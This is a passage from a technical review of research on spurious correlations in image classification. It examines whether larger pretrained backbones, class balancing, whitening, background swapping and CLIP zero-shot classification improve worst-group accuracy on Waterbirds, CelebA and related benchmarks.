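*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses a theoretical model that fits this pattern. In the model, a weak and a strong pretrained network both represent the core features completely, but the weak one mixes them with more group features. If the core features take up $d_z$ dimensions and a network combines each with $p$ group terms (counting a constant), a linear classifier has to estimate $p\,d_z$ coefficients. With $d_z=10$, that is 50 coefficients for a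 weak network with $p=5$ and 20 for a strong one with $p=2$, so the strong network needs fewer labelled images. Liu and colleagues assume this difference between the networks rather than measure it, so their model is only a possible explanation of why size might help.

Enlarging the image provides some of the gain from a larger model with less computation. It adds no detail, but it spreads the bird over more patches and raises ViT-S's accuracy by 8.9 points. On enlarged images, ViT-S comes close to the accuracy of ViT-B on the originals, and ViT-B matches that of ViT-L. ViT-S needs 47 billion arithmetic operations per enlarged image, while ViT-G needs 304 billion per image at the original resolution. ViT-L gains only 1.0 point from enlargement.

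### Pretraining collections and the bird photographs

The birds in Waterbirds come from the Caltech-UCSD photographs. If a pretraining dataset includes those photographs or close copies, the network has already been trained on some of the test birds. DINOv2 was pretrained on LVD-142M, and Rammohan and colleagues report no check for this overlap.

Overlap would be less serious here than in labelled pretraining. DINOv2 learns without labels, and Waterbirds gives each bird a new background, so the network could not have memorized the label for each image. Its features could still be unusually good for those birds. Larger networks can also memorize more individual photographs, so overlap could exaggerate the benefit of size. Testing the same frozen backbones on bird photographs taken after the pretraining data was collected would show how much overlap matters.

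Rammohan and colleagues' other results suggest that the choice of pretraining matters more than the number of parameters. For each of five self-supervised model families, they used the smallest model to select two small crops from each image, computed the crops' features with the largest model, and trained a logistic regression on them. iBOT combines DINO's method with filling in hidden parts of the image, and DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2.

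| Largest model | Parameters | Pretraining collection | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 86M | ImageNet-1k | 72.1% |
| iBOT ViT-L/16 | 307M | ImageNet-1k | 76.2% |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | 632M | ImageNet-1k | 37.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 1.1B | LVD-142M | 95.3% |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B/16 | 6.7B | LVD-1689M | 92.8% |

DINOv3 has six times as many parameters as DINOv2 and does slightly worse. The MAE has twice as many as the iBOT model and scores 39 points lower, though poorly chosen crops may contribute to that. DINOv2's ViT-L, with 300 million parameters, reaches 93.1% on a single crop, 17 points above iBOT's ViT-L, which is nearly the same size. Size therefore doesn't explain this gap, but the gap can't be attributed to the larger image collection alone, because the two models also differ in training method and patch size.

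### Birds in the centre of the picture

Cropping images to the central 128 by 128 pixels raised WGA by 6.0 points for ViT-S and 2.1 for ViT-G. Randomly placed crops lowered it to 32.4% for ViT-S. Rammohan and colleagues explain that Waterbirds is strongly biased towards images with the bird in the centre, so a fixed crop removes much of the misleading background without locating the bird.

They checked this by sorting the 5,794 test images by the bird's distance from the centre. With ViT-S features, the centre-crop classifier was right on 93.1% of the 58 most central birds and 84.5% of the 58 least central. A classifier that instead used a crop chosen from the backbone's attention was right on 91.4% of both sets. The centre-crop classifier's lower accuracy on off-centre birds fits the explanation, but the error counts are small. It made 4 errors on the most central birds and 9 on the least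 central, while the attention-crop classifier made 5 on each set.

The worst-group figures for these subsets are even less reliable. Rammohan and colleagues use them to criticise iFAM, a method that trains a backbone and its attention masks on Waterbirds itself. iFAM's WGA was 100% on the most central birds and 81.8% on the least central, which they take as a sign that it exploits the centre bias. But 81.8% is 9 out of 11, so the drop seems to come from two misclassified birds. They acknowledge that small groups make these subsets noisy. On the 580 least central images, iFAM still scored 92.3%, compared with 84.6% for the attention-guided crop.

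A network can score well on Waterbirds by giving extra weight to the centre of every image, so a larger backbone's higher WGA does not necessarily mean that it is better at finding the object in a cluttered scene.

### Why smaller models may locate birds better

Larger self-supervised transformers tend to place less of their attention on the object. Rammohan and colleagues measured how much of the class token's last-layer attention to image patches fell inside the annotated box around each bird. For DINOv2, the share fell from 82.0% in ViT-S to 76.4%, 65.0% and 60.8% in the three larger models. DINO, DINOv3, iBOT and MAE also had their highest share in the smallest model. A small model can still have a low share, however. A DeiT-S pretrained with labels had a share of only 39.4%, compared with 68.9% for a DINO model with the same architecture and pretraining images.

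The large models do locate the bird, but they do it best before the last layer. In DINOv2's ViT-G, which has 40 layers, attention to the bird peaks at layer 32. After that, the class token shifts its attention towards register tokens, which are extra inputs that correspond to no part of the image. Their share of its attention rises from 41% to 55%, while the share of its patch attention inside the bird's bounding box falls by 13 points. ViT-S and ViT-B show no such shift. Registers can't be the whole cause, because attention to the bird declines even more steeply with model size in DINOv2 models without them. Rammohan and colleagues also ruled out the simpler explanation that averaging over more attention heads blurs a large model's attention map.

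One experiment tested whether location affects worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It used one model's attention to choose a crop 64 pixels wide and another model to compute the crop's features.

| Crop chosen by | ViT-S features | ViT-G features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S attention | 80.4% | 94.4% |
| ViT-G attention | 71.7% | 89.9% |

Crops chosen using ViT-S attention work better with either model's features, by 8.7 and 4.5 points. Replacing ViT-S features with ViT-G features adds more, 14.0 or 18.2 points. The larger model's advantage on Waterbirds therefore comes from its better features for what is in the crop, which more than make up for its worse localization. Crops centred on the annotated box gave 93.8% with ViT-G features, so ViT-S attention was about as useful as the human annotations.

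Good localization helps only modestly on this dataset. ViT-G scores 92.8% on full images and 94.9% with the fixed centre crop. The best combination, two crops chosen by ViT-S, reaches 95.3%. If waterbirds on land are the worst group in both cases, that is only two or three more birds classified correctly than with the centre crop.

This approach fails on CelebA. A logistic regression on frozen DINOv2 ViT-S features of the full image had an average accuracy of 94.2% but identified only 31.1% of blond men. Attention-guided crops reduced that to 23.3%, because the attention falls on the face or lower body instead of the hair. A small trained adapter that redirected attention to the hair raised accuracy on blond men to 66.1% and average accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%, still below the 94.2% for full images. Rammohan and colleagues tested only ViT-S on CelebA, so these results don't show whether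 a larger DINOv2 backbone would help.

### Whitening and the preference for high-variance features

A linear probe's WGA depends on the scale of the features as well as the information in them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* explains why. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along the $k$-th principal direction and $w_k$ the classifier's weight on that direction. The direction then contributes $v_k=\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,w_k$ standard deviations to the classifier's output, up to sign. The usual penalty on large weights becomes

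$$\tau\|w\|_2^2=\tau\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1. An equally strong contribution to the output costs $0.04\tau$ from the background and $\tau$ from the bird, so the classifier favours the background. Whitening gives every direction the same variance and removes the difference. The maximum-margin classifier has the same preference.

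The study tested this with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, balancing the two classes but using no group labels. Whitening the features before fitting the classifier raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 over standardized ones. Standardization, which only scales each feature to unit variance, lowered WGA by about 10 points compared with no processing. Whitening also helped the ResNet-50 on CelebA.

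The researchers had first fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on each dataset for 50 epochs, so these features were not purely pretrained. Their Waterbirds validation set also contains only 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133, which limits DFR's balanced samples to 52 images. This may be one reason whitening improved DFR on Waterbirds, and it makes those DFR scores hard to compare with others.

The study does not compare backbones of different sizes, but its 13.5-point gain with the same backbone is larger than the 11.3-point gap between DINOv2's ViT-S and ViT-B. A larger model could have a higher linear-probe WGA simply because the bird accounts for more of the variance in its features. Repeating the DINOv2 comparison on whitened features would show how much of the gain from size remains.

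### Claims about scale that Waterbirds can support

Waterbirds still supports the practical claim that, for a task close to the pretraining data, a larger backbone from the same family usually gives a higher WGA. The DINOv2 results are better evidence for this than comparisons that also change the pretraining set, because all four sizes belong to one pretraining family.

The benchmark provides much weaker evidence that scale helps a network learn the right features from skewed data, because a strongly pretrained network already has those features before fine-tuning begins. Ghosal and Li's gains of 6 to 28 points from ImageNet-21k may arise because the larger dataset makes networks less dependent on backgrounds in general, or simply because it teaches them more about birds. Pretraining matched networks of different sizes with and without the Waterbirds species would distinguish these explanations.

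Waterbirds is also becoming too easy to be useful for ranking the best backbones. After DFR, DINOv2's ViT-L and ViT-G differ by 0.7 points, which is about five birds if waterbirds on land are the worst group. Smaller backbones trained without group labels still have enough room for improvement to measure differences, but a gain there needs to be confirmed on a task that pretraining has not largely solved.

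## How the fine-tuning data limits the benefit of a larger backbone

Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on plain grey backgrounds showed that a classifier can rely on the background even when its backbone represents birds well. *HSFM* (2026) also starts from the observation that the failure often lies in the decision rule rather than the features, and describes a method for training a classifier on the features of a frozen backbone. A larger backbone may supply better features, but the fine-tuning images largely determine which of them the classifier uses.

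### Balancing the classes

Balancing the classes requires only the class labels that every training set has, while balancing the groups also requires a label for each image's background or gender. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.71 non-blond people for every blond one. LaBonte and colleagues compared four ways to balance the classes.

- Subsetting deletes random images from the larger class before training until both classes are the same size.
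- Upsampling keeps every image. For each training example, it picks one of the two classes with equal probability and then a random image from that class.
- Upweighting also keeps every image, but multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the class ratio, so an error on a waterbird counts 3.31 times as much as one on a landbird.
- The mixture method deletes images from the larger class until the ratio reaches a chosen value, such as 2 to 1, and then upsamples the smaller class.

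Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average. The table shows how balancing changes the groups. The numbers after subsetting are expected values because subsetting deletes data at random.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | After subsetting | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
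| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 12,550 | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 11,717 | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 22,880 | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Subsetting raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and lowered it on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it keeps every blond man and deletes only non-blond people, of whom there are plenty of both genders. On Waterbirds, it deletes about 128 of the 184 images of landbirds on water, the only images from which the network can learn that a bird in front of water can be a landbird.

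LaBonte and colleagues attribute the drop on Waterbirds to the smaller share of landbirds on water. But upsampling reduces that share to the same 2.5%, and it gave a much higher WGA than subsetting. The network sees 184 distinct landbirds on water with upsampling and only 56 with subsetting, so the drop is probably caused by the loss of distinct counterexamples.

Upsampling has the opposite weakness. On CelebA, it draws each photograph of a blond person about 3.4 times per epoch and each of the others about 0.6 times, if an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has images. Over 20 epochs, the network sees each photograph of a blond man about 67 times. This repetition made WGA collapse until it was no better than without balancing, and upweighting led to the same collapse. Training on CelebA ran for about three times as many steps as usual, so the effect may be milder in ordinary practice.

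These results fit Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, in which deleting images still changes the solution when reweighting the loss no longer does. Under this model, there is also no reason to expect subsetting to help on Waterbirds, because counterexamples make up 5% of the images before and after it.

With the largest ConvNeXt-V2 (Base), the mixture method at a ratio of 2 to 1 gave the best WGA on Waterbirds, 81.1%. This ratio keeps about 111 images of landbirds on water and draws each waterbird only twice as often as each landbird. Upsampling alone reached 79.9%, and the 1.2-point difference is too small to show that the mixture is better. On CelebA, subsetting did best, with 74.1%. All three figures are averages over three runs. Choosing the method by worse-class accuracy on validation images, which needs no group labels, gave the same results as choosing by WGA.

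The 74.1% is 23 points above the 51% that Izmailov and colleagues got from the best of 78 backbones without balancing. Their fine-tuning settings were different, but the gap is too large to dismiss. On CelebA, changing the class proportions evidently improves accuracy on blond men more than choosing the best available backbone does.

Part of that gain probably comes from a lower threshold for predicting "blond". Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of "blond" by 5.71 for every photograph, so a well-calibrated classifier that assigned "blond" a probability of 15% would now assign it 50%. The classifier therefore labels more people of both genders blond, which corrects its errors on some blond men but also mislabels some people who are not blond.

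### Model size with and without balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six ConvNeXt-V2 networks of different sizes, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, using the same fine-tuning settings for each. The paper's text gives a range of 3.4 to 101 million parameters, but its list of models puts the largest ConvNeXt-V2 at 87.7 million.

When the balancing method suited the dataset, WGA rose with model size on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, WGA stayed about the same or fell as models grew. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the accuracy for each model size. The sharpest declines were in language models tested on CivilComments, a set of online comments.

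Increasing model size reportedly adds up to 12 points for models that fit the training set perfectly and up to 40 points for models that don't. The 40-point figure comes from fine-tuning BERT language models with 4.4 to 109 million parameters on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. MultiNLI was the only one of the four datasets that no model fitted completely. Its classes are already equal in size, so balancing them did not contribute to the gain. For vision, the relevant figure is the 12 points, which the paper does not attribute to a particular dataset.

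Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising as the ConvNeXt-V2 networks grew past the size at which they fitted every training image, whereas it fell past that point in Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted random-feature models. The difference is plausible because each ConvNeXt-V2 size has its own pretrained features, while the random-feature models all shared one frozen backbone.

The experiments don't show whether a larger backbone improves worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy predicts. LaBonte and colleagues plot average accuracy on the training images, find that it always rises with model size, and conclude that it behaves very differently from worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on training images is weak evidence of how much better the larger networks classify new ones.

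Pham and colleagues had found that larger pretrained ResNets did better on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues also reran this comparison, using ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. They fine-tuned each network in full and, separately, only its last layer, both with and without class balancing.

| Dataset | Effect of balancing on ResNet WGA | Effect of balancing on the trend with size |
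|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | depends on size | much more favourable to large networks |
| CelebA | much higher | no change |

On Waterbirds, the trend improved under both kinds of training, so Pham and colleagues probably underestimated the benefit of size when the classes are balanced. On CelebA, balancing helped ResNets of every size about equally, so the positive trend comes from ConvNeXt-V2 and three Swin transformers that behaved similarly. One possible reason is that ConvNeXt-V2 gets wider at every step up in size, whereas ResNets from 50 layers upward only get deeper. The experiments did not separate the effects of width and depth.

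### Unequal spread within a class

Balancing the classes leaves the groups within each class unequal, and LaBonte and colleagues looked for traces of this in the features. They fine-tuned a 15-million-parameter ConvNeXt-V2 with the best balancing method for each dataset and computed the covariance matrix of the features in every group. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the variance along the direction in which the group's features vary most. For each class $y$, they took the ratio

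$$\rho^{(y)}=\frac{\lambda_1(\text{rarer group in class } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{commoner group in class } y)}.$$

The ratio was at least 1 in every class and run except one run on CelebA, so the rarer group's features are more spread out, which might make the group harder to classify. In support of this, the class with the larger ratio had the larger accuracy gap between its groups in all three runs on CelebA and in two of the three on Waterbirds.

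Each image dataset has only two classes, so guessing would have about an 11% chance of matching at least five times out of six. The match on CelebA is also unsurprising because only the blond class contains a rare group.

Sample size may also account for some of the ratio, since estimates of a covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue are too high when there are few images. For 640 uncorrelated features with variance 1, the true largest eigenvalue is 1, but the estimate would be about 19 from 56 images and about 3 from 1,057. The error is smaller for real features because they are correlated, but a fair comparison would still use the same number of images from each group.

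### Extrapolation and bias

Class balancing makes a larger backbone more useful. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Joshua Vendrow and Aleksander Mądry examine what pretraining can fix without such a change to the data. They distinguish two reasons why a classifier may fail on new images.

A classifier fails to extrapolate if the test images contain something that its training images could not reasonably have contained, such as night scenes when the training photographs were all taken in daytime. The researchers call such a change out-of-support. In an in-support change, every test image could have appeared in training, and only the proportions differ. If 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a network may learn to use the setting and then fail on outdoor cats, even though it has seen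 some. That failure comes from bias in the data. The researchers argue that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

Their argument begins with logistic regression on inputs $x_i\in\mathbb{R}^d$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$. Suppose all training inputs lie in a subspace $W$, because some property, such as darkness, never varies. Training starts at weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which stand for the result of pretraining, and follows the gradient

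$$\nabla L(w)=-\sum_i\frac{y_i\,x_i}{1+e^{y_i w^\top x_i}}.$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so every step stays within $W$ and the part of $w_{\text{init}}$ perpendicular to $W$ never changes. Inside $W$ the loss is strictly convex, so if it has a minimum, training reaches the same point $w^*$ from any start. The final weights are therefore

$$\hat w=w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}.$$

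For inputs inside $W$, the training data alone fix the predictions. Pretraining affects only inputs with a component outside $W$.

In a toy version of Waterbirds, each image has two features, $+1$ or $-1$ for the bird and $+1$ or $-1$ for the background, and a few labels are wrong so that the loss has a minimum. By the theorem, if the training set contains even a few images whose bird and background don't match, the inputs span the whole plane and the starting weights make no difference. If it contains none, every input is a multiple of $(1,1)$. A waterbird on land, $(1,-1)$, is perpendicular to all of them, so training doesn't change the model's output on it. That output is the initial weight on the bird minus the initial weight on the background, so pretraining alone would determine the prediction.

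In the theorem, pretraining sets only the classifier's starting weights, but in real networks it also creates the features that the classifier takes as input. Replacing DINOv2's smallest backbone with its largest changes every input $x_i$, and the theorem doesn't cover that change. The evidence for the claim is therefore mainly experimental.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues count pretraining as helping only if it provides effective robustness relative to models trained from scratch. A higher worst-group accuracy does not count if it comes with a matching rise in average accuracy.

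### Tinted and upside-down images

The researchers tested the claim by altering ImageNet in four ways. As a baseline, they trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each altered training set and recorded its accuracy at different epochs. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model and a second pretrained ViT of the same size.

| Alteration | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
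|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a colour specific to their class, half a random one | random colour | close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are rare | the same 500 classes are common | close to zero |
| New tint | no tint | random colour | substantial |
| Flip | upright | upside down | substantial |

Pretraining gave effective robustness only when the test images contained something new. This result hardly changed when the researchers varied the strength of the bias, except that pretrained models did show some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the colour of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that such a strong bias is close to an out-of-support change, because images with a random colour are scarce. Pretraining may help a network generalize from those few images.

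The exception matters for Waterbirds because the bias there is even stronger, at 95%, so by the researchers' own reasoning pretraining may help. This is hard to check because networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds, such as Kulkarni and colleagues' ViT, have far lower average accuracy than pretrained ones and so can't serve as a baseline with matching average accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues found gains from larger models on class-balanced Waterbirds, but these are also hard to count as evidence for or against the claim, since they may reflect better average accuracy.

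Cohen-Wang and colleagues also evaluated 55 pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, using images that other researchers had collected. The largest model had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. No model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original. Some models did far better on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings.

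The researchers trained a classifier to estimate how likely each image was to come from ImageNet, so that they could separate the two kinds of change within each test set. Pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on drawings that looked unlike ImageNet than on those that looked like it. But only 162 of the roughly 51,000 drawings were classed as ImageNet-like, so the estimate for that group is imprecise.

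The paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that more pretraining data and larger models cannot overcome biases in the dataset. The tint experiments used a single network size, and the large models were tested on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy may drop simply because the images are harder. Izmailov and colleagues' CelebA results support the conclusion more directly, because none of their 78 fine-tuned backbones reached a worst-group accuracy far above 50%.

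If pretraining and balancing correct different mistakes, combining them should help more than either alone. This was tested on satellite images with a ResNet-50, measuring accuracy on the worst world region in years later than those in the training set. CLIP pretraining and balancing with DFR each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. This agrees with LaBonte and colleagues' finding that larger models helped only after suitable balancing.

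### Sixty-four photographs instead of CelebA

If pretraining handles extrapolation, a fine-tuning set can be small and narrow as long as it is free of the bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA's hair-colour task. They used only photographs of women and changed each woman's hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse, with an image-editing model. They used a mask to restrict the edit to the hair, because the model also tended to alter skin tone and eye colour. The dataset included both the original and the edited copy of each photograph, so attributes other than hair colour, such as age and hairstyle, were equally common in both classes.

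The paper compares CLIP's ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on 64 of these images with the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA. The baseline is 100 ResNets trained from scratch on 5% to 100% of CelebA. The paper shows the accuracies only in a plot.

| Starting weights | Fine-tuning or training data | Average accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all of CelebA | high | very little |
| CLIP | 64 edited and original images | high | high |
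| Random | many more edited and original images | much lower | substantial |

The network fine-tuned on 64 images classified men well, and better than networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data, even though none of the 64 images showed a man. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also gave high accuracy and effective robustness, though the edited pairs worked better.

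The small dataset has an advantage in this comparison because it involves far fewer training updates. The researchers began with CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond" and fine-tuned it for 16 epochs. The small dataset's 64 images fit in one batch of 64, so the model received only 16 updates, at a low learning rate. Fine-tuning on all of CelebA takes thousands. The small dataset may therefore have left the original CLIP classifier, which never learned CelebA's bias, largely intact.

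The spurious-tint experiment in the paper's appendix makes this explanation more likely, because fine-tuning on biased data still gave substantial effective robustness when the settings barely changed a zero-shot classifier. The main comparison on CelebA doesn't include CLIP before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much the 64 images added. Regardless of that amount, the comparison shows that fine-tuning on the full dataset does harm, because the same backbone ends up less robust after 162,770 biased images than after 64 unbiased ones.

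### Training without any counterexamples

A group missing from the training set counts as out-of-support in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' scheme, so pretraining could help under their rule. Roder and Schweighofer (June 2026) tested this case by removing both minority groups (240 images) from Waterbirds and fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 and a pretrained ViT on the other 4,555 images.

Besides standard methods, they tested two that alter the training images. A 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg uses the supplied outline of every bird to make extra images with either the bird or the background replaced. Roder and Schweighofer's own three-step method, background swapping, needs only rough outlines for 287 images, which one person marked in just over four hours.

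1. A small network learns from the 287 images to find the bird in every training image.
2. An image-completion model fills the hole that remains when the bird is cut out.
3. During training, the method pastes each bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

| Method | ResNet-50, with minority images | ResNet-50, without | ViT, with minority images | ViT, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
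| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

Under ERM, removing the minority images lowered worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, by 41.5 points for the ResNet-50 and 41.7 for the ViT. Group DRO and DFR could not prevent the drop, because without minority images the groups are the same as the classes, so these methods can balance only the classes. Class balancing would fail for the same reason. LaBonte and colleagues don't expect their findings to carry over to datasets with no minority images.

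Even so, the networks used more than the background, since relying on it alone would give a WGA of zero. Half of the test images come from the minority groups, so the ResNet-50's unweighted average of 68.4% means it classified at least 37% of the minority images correctly, and the ViT's 62.5% means at least 25%.

These results show no sign that transformers cope better with missing counterexamples, which Ghosal and colleagues' experiment removing waterbirds on land had suggested. But the comparison is too rough to rank the two architectures. Roder and Schweighofer used a general recipe to transfer their settings from the ResNet-50 to the ViT without retuning, and the ViT's ERM score with minority images had a large standard deviation of 10.4 points.

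The low ERM scores show that ordinary pretraining is not enough to make a network rely on the bird rather than the background when both predict the label equally well. They don't refute the claim that pretraining helps with extrapolation, because Roder and Schweighofer did not train any network from scratch, and such a network might have done even worse.

The toy model suggests why it may not be. A new last layer starts with no preference for either cue. Suppose the backbone represents the bird with strength $\beta$ and the background with strength $\sigma$. Every training input is then $y(\beta,\sigma)$, so training from zero weights gives a classifier proportional to $(\beta,\sigma)$. On an image with a mismatched background, its output in the correct direction is proportional to

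$$\beta^2-\sigma^2.$$

The prediction is right only if the backbone represents the bird more strongly than the background. A larger backbone helps in this model if it raises $\beta$ relative to $\sigma$, and has no effect if it strengthens both equally.

Changing the training images raised WGA much more than any change of backbone plausibly could. Without minority images, background swapping raised WGA by 58.8 points for the ResNet-50 and 68.4 for the ViT. Adding the real minority images raised it by only about 1 point more. However, Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for background swapping because its images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the altered training images closely resemble the test set.

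Two other datasets in the paper avoid this problem because an image generator produced each picture whole. Spawrious has four dog breeds, and Spurious Vehicles has four types of vehicle. In the versions considered here, each class appears in two settings during training and only in two others at test time, so the training set contains no counterexamples.

| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-50 | Background swapping, ResNet-50 |
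|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, easy | 81.1% | 92.6% |
| Spawrious, medium | 50.7% | 78.0% |
| Spawrious, hard | 51.3% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.2% |

ERM does far better on the dogs than on the vehicles, although the two datasets have the same design. Pretraining that covers dogs well would explain this, and Roder and Schweighofer make the same point about the large general-purpose models they tested on Spawrious. The vehicle dataset also has only 4,096 images, which may account for some of the difference.

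ImageNet contains many birds as well as dogs, yet the ResNet-50 still scored only 33.4% on Waterbirds, so having similar objects in the pretraining data is not enough. In Spawrious, two breeds share each pair of settings, so a network has to use the dog's appearance to tell them apart. But when Waterbirds is stripped of its minority groups, the background alone is enough to classify every training image, so fine-tuning does not require the network to use the bird features it learned in pretraining.

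## CLIP backbones used zero-shot, with a linear probe and after fine-tuning

Classifying images zero-shot lets CLIP models avoid training on skewed data, but does not by itself make them robust. The same CLIP ResNet-50 has a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 8%, 37% or 84%, depending on how researchers turn its features into a classifier.

### From captions to a classifier

CLIP's image network and text network both output vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Training uses batches of $N$ images with their captions. If $u_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ the embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, the loss for image $i$ is

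$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot t_j/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a small number. The loss falls as the image moves closer to its own caption than to the other $N-1$ captions, and a matching term does the same for each caption. SigLIP 2, a newer model family, instead makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing of an image with a caption.

In zero-shot classification, the text network turns the two prompts into vectors $v_{\text{water}}$ and $v_{\text{land}}$, and the prediction for an image with embedding $u$ is "waterbird" if

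$$u\cdot(v_{\text{water}}-v_{\text{land}})>0.$$

Small differences are enough to decide it. At $\tau=0.01$, similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 already give the first label a probability of 88%.

This is a linear classifier on the image features, just like a linear probe, but its weights come from the text network.

| Use | Source of the image features | Source of the classifier's weights |
|---|---|---|
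| Zero-shot | web images and captions | web images and captions, through the prompt |
| Linear probe | web images and captions | target dataset |
| Full fine-tuning | web images and captions, then target dataset | target dataset |

Zero-shot CLIP keeps any bias from its web pretraining data, while a linear probe or fine-tuning can also pick up bias from the Waterbirds or CelebA training data.

### The same frozen features with different classifiers

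*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) compares zero-shot classification, linear probes and adapters on frozen backbones from OpenAI's CLIP release. An adapter is a two-layer network that transforms an image's embedding before it is compared with the text prompts. Ordinary adapters, like the linear probes, are trained with ERM.

Their own method, the contrastive adapter, tries to bring the groups within each class closer together:

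1. Make a first guess at every training image's label, either with the zero-shot classifier or by clustering the embeddings. Zhang and Ré used clustering for Waterbirds and CelebA.
2. Take a wrongly guessed image as an anchor. Correctly guessed images of the same class become its positives, since they probably belong to another group.
3. Choose negatives from the images of the other class that are closest to the anchor.
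4. Train the adapter to pull the anchor towards its positives and away from its negatives, while also keeping images close to the prompt for their own class.

Zhang and Ré chose the prompts, training settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so even their zero-shot results depend on group labels for the validation images. No step uses group labels for the training images.

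Each cell lists average accuracy, then WGA. The mixed classifier averages the weights of the zero-shot classifier and the probe, in proportions also chosen on the validation set.

| Classifier | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 92.2% / 36.6% | 87.3% / 25.7% | 81.9% / 74.0% | 71.9% / 62.1% |
| Linear probe | 93.5% / 7.9% | 97.6% / 65.9% | 94.7% / 11.9% | 94.7% / 28.3% |
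| Ordinary adapter | 96.0% / 60.8% | 97.8% / 78.4% | 94.2% / 36.1% | 94.2% / 36.7% |
| Mixed | 91.0% / 49.8% | 97.6% / 65.9% | 88.6% / 85.6% | 87.4% / 80.0% |
| Contrastive adapter | 89.4% / 83.7% | 96.2% / 86.9% | 90.7% / 90.0% | 90.4% / 84.6% |

The Waterbirds averages must have been weighted by each group's share of the training set. The ResNet-50 probe has a WGA of 7.9% and an average of 93.5%, but an unweighted test average could not exceed 90% with a WGA that low.

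A linear probe raises ViT-L/14's WGA on Waterbirds by 40 points. On CelebA, it lowers the WGA of both backbones, by 62 and 34 points, while raising their average accuracy by 13 and 23 points. Choosing between zero-shot use and a probe by average accuracy alone would favor the probe in all four columns, including the three where its WGA is lower.

The ResNet-50 probe's 7.9% on Waterbirds looks like a result of poor fitting rather than poor features. Zhang and Ré tried three learning rates and used the highest for every probe, so a higher one might have worked better. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*. They kept CLIP's networks frozen and used ERM on Waterbirds to learn the prompt's words as numerical vectors. This also produces a linear classifier on the ResNet-50's features, but its WGA is 61.7%.

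On CelebA, the zero-shot classifier and the probe make opposite mistakes. Average accuracy and WGA imply that the zero-shot ResNet-50 labels at least 16% of non-blond people as blond, and the zero-shot ViT-L/14 at least 26%. The ResNet-50 probe labels at most about 5% of non-blond people as blond, but it misses 88% of blond men. Part of the zero-shot classifier's high WGA therefore comes from a low threshold for "blond". Because the two classifiers' errors partly cancel, mixing one with a WGA of 74.0% and one with 11.9% can produce a classifier with 85.6%.

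### Small and large CLIP backbones

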